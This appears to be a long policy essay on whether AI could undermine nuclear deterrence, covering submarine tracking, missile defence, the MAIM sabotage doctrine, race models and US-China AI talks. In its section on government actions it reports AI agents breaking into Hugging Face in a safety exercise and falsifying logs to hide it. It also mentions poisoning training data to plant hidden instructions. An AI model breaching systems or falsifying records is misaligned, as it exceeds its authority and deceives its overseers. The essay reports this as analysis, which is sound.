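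Satellite radar works through cloud and darkness, which removes some of those hiding places. But *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, found that defenders could defeat radar tracking with countermeasures that were inexpensive or already available. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* considered several kinds of sensor working together and reached a similar conclusion for the present and the near future. The countermeasures do have drawbacks. Driving nuclear missiles faster, for instance, makes accidents more likely.

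### Command and control

To prevent retaliation by cutting communications, an attacker would have to cut every route an order could take to the surviving weapons. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI cannot do much about those, because even an attacker who knows exactly where they are may be unable to destroy them with a direct nuclear hit.

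AI could help more with cyberattacks, which Winter-Levy considers the hardest part of the problem to assess. The necessary software flaws may already exist. But to use one at a chosen moment, a hacker usually has to stay inside the network beforehand, and a government that discovers the intrusion may think an attack is about to begin. The hacker also cannot test the attack on the real network, and a simulation is only as accurate as the hacker's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world. Defenders will also use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, said on Schneider's podcast that AI would greatly help early warning and detection.

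A cyberattack on communications cannot replace the search for nuclear forces, because some of them can retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Dead Hand system serves a similar purpose. Even where an order is needed, delaying it would do little against a submarine the attacker had not found, because the submarine would still be there when communications returned.

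### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads and hit them. The American system built for this purpose, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has hit its target in a little over half of some 20 intercept tests since 1999, under conditions its operators had planned. If each interceptor has a 0.55 chance of success and the misses are independent, a defence needs five interceptors to have a better than 0.97 chance of stopping each warhead, or 500 interceptors for 100 warheads. A decoy that diverted the first interceptor might also divert the other four, so the number needed could be much higher.

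AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict trajectories faster and design lighter interceptors. But the software has to be trained on examples, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests. They can also launch more warheads, attack the defence itself or use missiles that manoeuvre. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles, which would bypass missile defences.

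Attacking with missiles has always been cheaper than defending against them. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the cost advantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, defending would become cheaper than attacking.

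Pimpale's evidence for large savings comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do much of that work. But even if both costs fell to zero, total spending would fall only by a factor of two or three. At a third of its old price, the interceptor in his example would still cost more than three times as much as the missile. He also expects savings in manufacturing and parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. His argument depends on similar savings throughout production.

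### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and they are generous to the attacker. A defender has 4 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. The attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each submarine and a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, and one success or failure does not affect the others. The chance of destroying everything is

0.95⁴ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81 × 0.37 ≈ 0.30.

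On average, this attack misses about one target in 104, yet it fails to disarm the defender 70 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every target, the attacker would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence can make up part of the difference. If 100 warheads survive and the defence stops each with a probability of 0.97, about three get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 5 per cent. The same defence is much more effective against one or two surviving launchers. If each launcher carries one warhead and each submarine carries 100, the defence raises the chance that no warhead lands from 30 per cent to about 80 per cent. Most of the remaining danger comes from the submarines, which is one reason the argument about transparent oceans matters so much.

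### When one breakthrough finds everything

Independence is the weakest assumption in that calculation. A method that exposes one submarine would probably expose others of the same type, perhaps all of them. Suppose a new sensor gives the attacker a 0.95 chance of destroying all four submarines and a 0.05 chance of destroying none. Suppose also that a separate method has a 0.99 chance of working against all 100 launchers.

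| | Each target independent | One method finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying all 4 submarines | 81% | 95% |
| Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of destroying everything | 30% | 94% |
| Submarines left if any survive | Usually 1 | Always 4 |

Each submarine and launcher is as likely to survive as before, but the attacker's chance of complete success has tripled. In the first-strike condition, with D at 1,000 and I at zero, the prize needed to justify an attack falls from about 2,300 to a little over 60. Failure would be worse, since four submarines would remain instead of one. But even if that made failure four times as bad, the prize needed would rise only to about 250.

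Linked failures can also help the defender. One good decoy might fool every sensor of the same kind, and one wrong assumption about where launchers go in wartime might spoil the whole search. An attacker could estimate a 0.95 success rate from repeated attempts if the targets are independent, but when everything depends on one new method, 0.95 is the attacker's confidence that the method will work at all.

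Testing could increase that confidence only so far. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds at least 99 times in 100, a military would need about 300 trials without a failure. Lalwani emphasises that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. A navy can practise part of one by secretly following submarines in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse the whole strike or observe how the enemy will hide once war seems close. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A cautious president would want to know how they could be sure, and peacetime tracking would provide only part of the evidence.

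### How many survivors are enough

The calculation so far has counted anything short of complete success as failure. Most academic theorists of mutual assured destruction do much the same because they share Waltz's view that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* applies this view to a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. At current stockpiles, the surviving 5 per cent would be about 220 Russian warheads or 31 Chinese ones.

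Damage limitation has long been American policy, and its supporters see a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20. For them, an AI that reduced retaliation from 300 warheads to five would matter a great deal. Winter-Levy says technology cannot settle this argument, since what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the leader and the stakes. A government that expects to lose 20 cities whatever it does may accept a plan that would lose only two, even if the same plan would look insane in a trade dispute.

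Leaders may also refuse to use an advantage that works. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Pimpale suggests that this restraint could weaken because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That would remove one moral objection to striking first, but it would not make the attacker's own cities safer.

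### Large and small arsenals

Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. The same is true for the rest of a nuclear force.

The United States depends most heavily on submarines. It has 14 that carry nuclear missiles, according to the Hoover Institution, and the Naval Submarine League expects them to carry nearly 70 per cent of the American strategic deterrent. It has no mobile land-based launchers, so a breakthrough in undersea detection would hurt it badly. But its submarines are probably the quietest in the world and can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, far from any rival's coast. No rival is known to have anywhere near a 95 per cent chance of destroying a given submarine. Even a rival that did would destroy all of ten at sea only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming the chances were independent.

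Russia has more ways to survive an attack than any other likely target of American AI. It has silos, mobile launchers, submarines in defended waters and Dead Hand. An attacker would need several breakthroughs at once, and each would have to work against a very large arsenal. Russia's main weakness is its limited ability to compete in AI.

China is more exposed today but improving faster. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's missile submarines were easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, though China's newer ones seem to be quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines in a crisis. China could also retaliate from its launchers and new silos. However, it keeps few warheads on its missiles in peacetime, so a surprise attack would be more dangerous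 to it than one that followed weeks of tension.

Britain usually has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol. An attacker that found it and hit the others in port would disarm the country. With only one submarine to find, the 0.95 in the illustration would apply to the whole British force, whether or not failures are independent. Britain's main advantage is that Russia, its most likely nuclear opponent, would have to search the Atlantic without the bases and allies that helped the United States track Soviet submarines. France is in a similar position but also has nuclear missiles on aircraft.

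North Korea's deterrent would probably erode first. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of its 60 or so warheads, about six would remain. A defence with an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one would stop all six about a quarter of the time. Against Russia, an attack and defence with the same success rates would leave 440 warheads, of which about 88 would get through. North Korea can also hit Seoul and Tokyo with shorter-range missiles, so a defence that protected only American cities would not make an attack safe for America's allies. India and Pakistan have larger arsenals than North Korea, but their main concern is each other, and neither has a comparable lead over the other in AI.

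### What present AI can tell us about later systems

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez's forecast is similar. Both rely on what engineers know now. Much more capable AI might overcome some of the limits they describe but not others.

The physical limits look the most durable. A more intelligent system cannot make seawater transparent to radar or recover a sound that faded before it reached any sensor. Edward Geist, the RAND scholar who expects AI to help with deception, argues that some of the search problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is unsure about this stronger claim.

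Cost limits are weaker. Stefanick's 100,000 drones are impractical mainly because they would be expensive to build and maintain. If each drone cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fleet would cost $1 trillion. If AI cut that tenfold, the fleet would cost $100 billion, about what the United States now spends on nuclear weapons in a year and a half. Price alone would then not be enough reason to dismiss the project, but the drones would still have to avoid detection and sabotage in waters near Russia and China.

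Methods that haven't been discovered yet are the hardest to judge. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. But they warned that a country would keep such a breakthrough secret, and that almost nobody can forecast the next one. They think AI suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, because it can try an enormous number of ideas. They estimate that for a few hundred dollars, AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, which could break codes. A team of human experts might spend a million dollars developing a single algorithm that is unlikely to work.

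They include identifying undersea vehicles among these problems, but that task fits less well than code-breaking. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, whereas checking a submarine detector requires recordings of real submarines, and a navy has the fewest recordings of the submarines that hide best. Success at problems whose answers are easy to check is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon find submarines, though it is better evidence that AI will find flaws in software.

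Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice if a country suddenly became much better at reading the satellite images it already collected, whereas they could see it filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, and would have time to respond. Mobile launchers are more exposed to this kind of surprise than submarines. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could outpace defenders, though armed forces would still need time to test a new capability and plan how to use it. A worried government need not wait for proof of a breakthrough to protect its launchers, because netting, decoys and less predictable movement are fairly cheap and do not require AI as good as its rival's.

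## Whether threats of AI sabotage would keep the peace

If large nuclear arsenals would survive AI-assisted attack for some years, a state that has one could fall behind in AI and still be able to retaliate, so it has less reason to attack a rival's AI projects. That weakens the case for MAIM, under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Wildeford and Delaney raise this objection, among others, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They add that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and could probably steal American models. The leader might therefore never get far enough ahead for a rival to risk war over it.

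Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become decisive during an intelligence recursion, when AI designs its own successors. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that even human-level AI would automatically bring dominance. A government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Nobody can settle this in advance, but MAIM requires only that a rival fear domination. The harder problem is whether that rival could do anything useful to prevent it.

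### Seeing a dangerous project in time

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories that one site in Indiana, built for Anthropic by Amazon, has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. Satellite images can reveal a site that large, but they can't show whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI.

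In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1949 paper filters on American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the explosion, but some senior American officials refused to believe their monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence. Governments may recognise it only gradually, and the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models suggests they can misjudge a rival's progress even when watching closely.

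*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI companies cannot reliably predict their own models' abilities. Those abilities also keep growing after training, as engineers find better ways to use a model. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it.

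Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects. They also expect a recursion to last months or years, but months may not be long enough. If a recursion took six months, and a rival needed three to detect it and two to agree on a response, only one month would remain for the sabotage to work.

Delaney, who later reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China could follow American projects fairly well because American companies guard their secrets poorly. But he notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore dismiss a project even if their spies report on it accurately. A more anxious government with the same reports could make the opposite mistake and attack an ordinary project.

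### Stopping a project or delaying it

AI companies check a model's performance throughout training and save copies of it, so they can discard damaged work and resume from an earlier copy. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware comes in different makes and belongs to different operators, who could switch off their machines once they noticed an attack.

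MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows both sides but has not stopped either in the games MIRI describes. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. Players may also be quicker than real governments to rebuild a bombed data centre.

Sabotage can slow a project without stopping it. If a project has two years of work left and loses two months' progress to sabotage every six months, it finishes in three years. To stop it altogether, saboteurs would have to destroy progress as fast as the engineers made it.

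Delay may be enough if it falls mainly on the leader. A country six months behind can catch up by delaying its rival six months, but if each side delays the other by the same amount, the gap doesn't change. Catching up prevents the rival from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, which is what the country most fears, but it also gives both countries strong reasons to hurry because they are now level.

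Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation raised a related difficulty in an earlier paper, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage, so it may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow and manage a race, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent a race.

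Tampering with training data may be the easiest form of sabotage. Help Net Security reports research finding that corrupting a language model takes nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large its training set is. Delaney writes that China might only have to claim that it had planted hidden instructions in American models, because the US military would then hesitate to trust them.

In a Modern War Institute essay, Rehman warns that corrupting a rival's data could damage the features that keep an advanced AI under control. A saboteur trying to make the AI useless might instead make it dangerous to everyone. Rehman suggests that nuclear powers may eventually put some kinds of tampering off limits for this reason. Bombing a data centre avoids this risk but is far more likely to start a war.

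### Where the red line would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to exploit this by "salami slicing", taking steps too small to justify an attack until it has nearly reached its goal. A recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would also be gradual. AI already helps researchers write code, and MIRI expects its contribution to rise smoothly, with no obvious day on which human researchers are no longer needed. A rival that waited for full automation before attacking would also have almost no margin for error.

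Hendrycks and Khoja think critics demand too much precision. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" still influence behaviour, and governments can clarify what they will tolerate during talks. If talks fail, a minor act of sabotage can show that a rival has gone too far. Delaney draws a parallel with Europe, where no rule specifies exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before NATO shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

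The parallel is helpful, but air forces have had decades to learn which flights are routine and which are threatening. Governments treat training a large AI model as ordinary business, and for MAIM to work, they would have to start treating some training runs as close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to happen as officials come to understand the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

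MIRI proposes instead to draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors can count chips and visit buildings more easily than they can judge how much research an AI is doing. But such a line would also delay medical, scientific and commercial uses of advanced AI, because they need the same chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. They say that if a red line at recursion proved too late, inspections would let states set earlier ones. They still disagree with MIRI about the regime's purpose. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from developing advanced AI at all, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep benefiting from AI while no one makes a sudden bid for dominance. An early line is easier to enforce, but a state that expects great gains from AI is less likely to accept it.

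### Attacking a nuclear power's data centres

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review implied that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this makes Chinese threats of sabotage hard to believe, since China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter. If those warnings protect American power grids from cyberattack, they may protect American data centres too, which would undermine MAIM.

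Whether a saboteur would accept the risk of an attack depends on the method. Suppose a rival's project has a 50% chance of success, its success would do the saboteur 1,000 units of harm, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it. The attack then prevents 250 units of harm on average. If a nuclear war would do 10,000 units of harm, the attack is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a war by less than 2.5 percentage points. Leaders might believe that a quiet cyberattack meets this condition, but they would find it much harder to believe that a missile strike on Indiana does.

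Starting with the quiet methods and escalating gradually, as MAIM proposes, would leave time to negotiate and help a government show that it was serious. But it would also alert the target, which could then disperse its computers and prepare to retaliate before the most destructive attacks began. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might prepare for sabotage by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. They call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines.

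During the 2026 war with Iran, after hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Iran threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates, part of a project called Stargate. Help Net Security reports that the strike never came. Fear of retaliation may have had nothing to do with this, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the episode is weak evidence of how China or Russia would behave.

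Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. If each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, 39 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM could easily fail even if each step is more likely than not.

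Hendrycks and Khoja say many of these dangers come from the race itself. Even without MAIM, countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might resort to war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's work. This fairly answers critics who blame MAIM for every risk of superintelligence. But MAIM would also make governments more accepting of sabotage and encourage them to leave their projects exposed, so its supporters have to show that these changes would do more good than harm.

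### When waiting brings no safety

A more theoretical objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, that is, no pair of policies that neither side would gain by changing alone. Mutual assured destruction has one because a state that strikes first expects devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that races may suffer nothing worse than a delay, and what it might gain has no obvious limit. If the potential gain is infinite, racing is worthwhile however small the chance of success.

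That reasoning is too broad, because an infinite prize would justify any gamble, including a nuclear first strike. If the prize is finite, rivals need a better chance of stopping the project as the prize grows. In the earlier example, where a project cost 50, they needed a 95 per cent chance of stopping it before a prize of 1,000 was no longer worth pursuing. For a prize of 10,000, they would need a 99.5 per cent chance. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race at all costs if it expected steadily harsher sabotage.

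Tan gives a different reason to doubt that states would hold back. In his model, two states race to deploy an AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks. Let a be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of deploying it, and D the harm that each state suffers if the AI is unsafe. The state that deploys first expects

aV − (1−a)D − I.

The other state wins nothing, but an unsafe AI harms it just as much, so it expects

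−(1−a)D.

Deploying first is therefore better than waiting whenever V exceeds I/a. The harm D does not affect the comparison because both states suffer it whichever of them deploys.

In the nuclear first-strike condition, the worse a war would be, the higher the threshold for attacking, because a state can avoid the war by waiting. In Tan's race, a worse catastrophe gives neither state more reason to stop, because a state that waits cannot avoid the catastrophe if its rival deploys the AI instead.

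A state gains from deploying the AI, compared with a world where nobody deploys it, only if the prize V exceeds (I + (1−a)D)/a. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state rushes to deploy an AI even though it expects to end up worse off. For example, if a is 0.8, I is 40 and D is 1,000, the race begins once V exceeds 50, but deployment is not worthwhile until V exceeds 300. If D doubles, the second threshold rises to 550 while the first stays at 50.

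Good intentions can make this worse. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Deploying first then seems to reduce its expected harm by 100, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would race even if the AI had no other value. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and notes that a frightening accident could speed up the race if each side blamed the other's carelessness.

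### The assumptions behind the race

The result follows from simple algebra, so its relevance to real governments depends on what Tan puts into the model:

- Two states care only about their average gains and losses.
- The winner takes nearly everything.
- An unsafe AI harms both states equally.
- If one state waits, the other deploys an AI that is just as likely to be unsafe.

The last assumption matters most. Elsewhere in the model, the chance that AI is safe rises with time spent on research, following the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning and t is the number of years. If λ is 0.5, that chance rises from 63 per cent after two years to 78 per cent after three. If one state's restraint led its rival to wait the extra year too, both would avoid an expected loss of about 145 when D is 1,000. The size of D would then affect the decision again, and waiting could be sensible.

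Whether a rival would respond that way depends partly on when it has to choose. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by RAND in 2025, in which no race has begun and states choose whether to start one. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model starts with the race already under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that an agreement would be much easier to reach early.

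Tan does not include sabotage, but he shows that a penalty falling only on the state that deploys first would raise its threshold. Sabotage can work in a similar way. Let p be the chance that a rival stops a project before deployment, and K any further loss that the rival inflicts on a project's owner when it does. If each side can sabotage the other equally well, and successful sabotage leaves neither with the AI, racing beats waiting only when V exceeds (I + pK)/((1−p)a). With the same figures as before, the suicide region becomes:

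| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Further loss to the racing state | Prize at which states race | Prize at which deployment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 350 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 500 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 350 | 600 |

Sabotage makes smaller prizes not worth racing for, as MAIM's supporters want. But the suicide region is 250 wide in every row, so a state that expects a large enough prize still races towards a result it expects to regret. D is also still missing from the formula for racing, so fear of a catastrophe restrains neither side. Any restraint comes from the chance of failure and from punishment the racing state suffers alone.

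This is a problem for threats that rely on escalation. If sabotage leads to a war that harms both countries equally, each suffers that harm whether it races or sabotages, so the harm cancels out just as D did. A country that neither raced nor sabotaged would avoid the war, but would let its rival finish its AI.

Inspections have mixed effects in Tan's model. If the leading state can verify that its rival is years behind, it can slow down and work on safety. Near the end of the race, the slower state may learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and be tempted to deploy an unsafe AI at once. Sabotage would give that state another option, which counts in MAIM's favour. Tan prefers to reduce the prize for winning. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the benefits would make both states wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.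 Enforcing such a promise against the owner of a superintelligence would be difficult.

### What governments have done

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In 2026 the two governments began talking about AI risks while continuing to compete.

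Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not limited by their name to systems far beyond human ability. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same terms but referred to AI instead, and said the next round would take place in November.

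Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* notes that the announcement left out the channel's format, the institutions involved and the procedures for responding. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. AI agents have already broken into private systems. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to report to each other.

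A working channel could help with one of MAIM's problems by letting a government tell its rival whether a failure was an accident or an attack before the rival misread it. It would do much less to show how close a secret project was to a recursion.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on developing more capable AI, the kind of red line MAIM would need.

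Trump's remarks suggest why such a limit would be difficult. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and supported moderate safety rules, but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". That view is close to Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything. A leader who holds it could still make an agreement, but would risk more by trusting the other side to keep it.

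Neither government is known to have adopted sabotage as a policy for deterring AI projects. The nearest thing in Washington is the CNAS report's recommendation that the government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, is a former White House official. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option and say that cyberattacks might avoid large-scale retaliation, though the article presents the report as a call for bombing.

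An editorial in China's state-run Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. One editorial is not Chinese policy, but it supports the critics' view that a country threatened with sabotage would see the threat as aggression, not the self-defence that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

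Covert sabotage could be under way without anyone outside the two governments knowing. That would still not be MAIM, because a threat can't influence a state's plans unless the state knows about it. The open attempts to slow a rival's AI are commercial. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The controls limit computing power, where MIRI would draw its red line, but they restrict only one side, and Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

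## How biological, AI and nuclear threats affect one another

American nuclear weapons would restrain a rival that wanted to bomb a data centre in Indiana. In Mauroni and Cross's Taiwan scenario, Chinese nuclear weapons would protect a government that used a pathogen. Many critics of the claim that biology or AI is replacing nuclear deterrence also argue that both make nuclear war more likely. They say biology and AI give governments new occasions to threaten nuclear war and may distort the information leaders would rely on when deciding whether to wage it.

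### Nuclear threats against biological attack

In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Bush did not mention nuclear weapons in the letter and had privately decided against using them. Iraq never fired its biological warheads. But Bush had also warned Iraq in the letter not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells, so it is hard to know how much the threat achieved.

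Eva Siegmann's *Deterrence without destruction* (European Leadership Network, 2024) lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as reserving the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks. Russia's November 2024 doctrine openly threatens a nuclear response to any use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. Britain's 2021 defence review was vaguer. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but left room for an exception if biological weapons, chemical weapons or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" made one necessary. Those technologies might one day include AI. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. India has made a similar promise, but its 2003 doctrine makes an exception for a major biological or chemical attack.

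A nuclear threat can deter a biological attack even if retaliation is unlikely. If an attacker would lose 100 times as much in a nuclear reply as it expects to gain from the attack, any chance of a reply above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. A victim with a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, and a one-in-ten chance of then using nuclear weapons, would have a 2 per cent chance of replying, which is above that threshold. But the threat would not deter a group with no territory to lose.

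Threatening nuclear retaliation for a biological attack can make such an attack less likely but nuclear war more likely. Suppose the threat halves the yearly chance of a major biological attack, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the government feels bound to carry out its threat, so the chance that it answers an attack with nuclear weapons rises from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. The yearly chance of nuclear retaliation then triples, from 0.05 per cent to 0.15 per cent. In 2000, the political scientist Scott Sagan called this danger a "commitment trap" and argued that the United States should not use nuclear threats to deter chemical and biological attacks.

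### The defence of ambiguity

A vague threat might avoid the trap. An enemy would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation, but the government would not be obliged to retaliate before it knew who attacked, and finding out could take months after a biological attack. Sagan thought even vague threats would commit a leader. A 2023 survey experiment by Michal Smetana and two colleagues suggests otherwise. Americans punished leaders who did not carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not those who did not carry out ambiguous ones. Leaders therefore risk less by making an ambiguous threat, but enemies may be less likely to believe it for the same reason.

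Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how much less credible a vague threat is than an explicit one. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia, still led by Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. In the vague version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so.

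Among 800 citizens, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent for an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft despite the threat fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The MPs' views changed much less. On average, they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning and 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of explicit threats on MPs "quite moderate".

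These results support the case for ambiguity, because MPs found a warning that never mentioned nuclear weapons almost nine-tenths as credible as an explicit threat. Explicit threats also provoked a stronger reaction from citizens, making them more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. But the scenario was a NATO air attack on Russian troops, which NATO could not have hidden. A state planning an anonymous biological attack might take a vague threat much less seriously.

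### Protection and transparency instead

Siegmann would rather not use nuclear threats to deter biological attacks at all, partly because such attacks are hard to trace. She also argues that extending nuclear threats to new purposes weakens the taboo against nuclear use. She favours deterrence by denial, which means detecting outbreaks early, developing medicines and vaccines faster, and stockpiling protective equipment.

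Siegmann also proposes a political deterrent based on Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets members call a meeting to discuss suspected violations. She wants accusers to publish their questions beforehand, support secret intelligence with evidence that others can check, and invite independent experts, so that a state planning to cheat would expect public exposure. She acknowledges that governments can misuse the procedure for disinformation. Russia used it in 2022 to press its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

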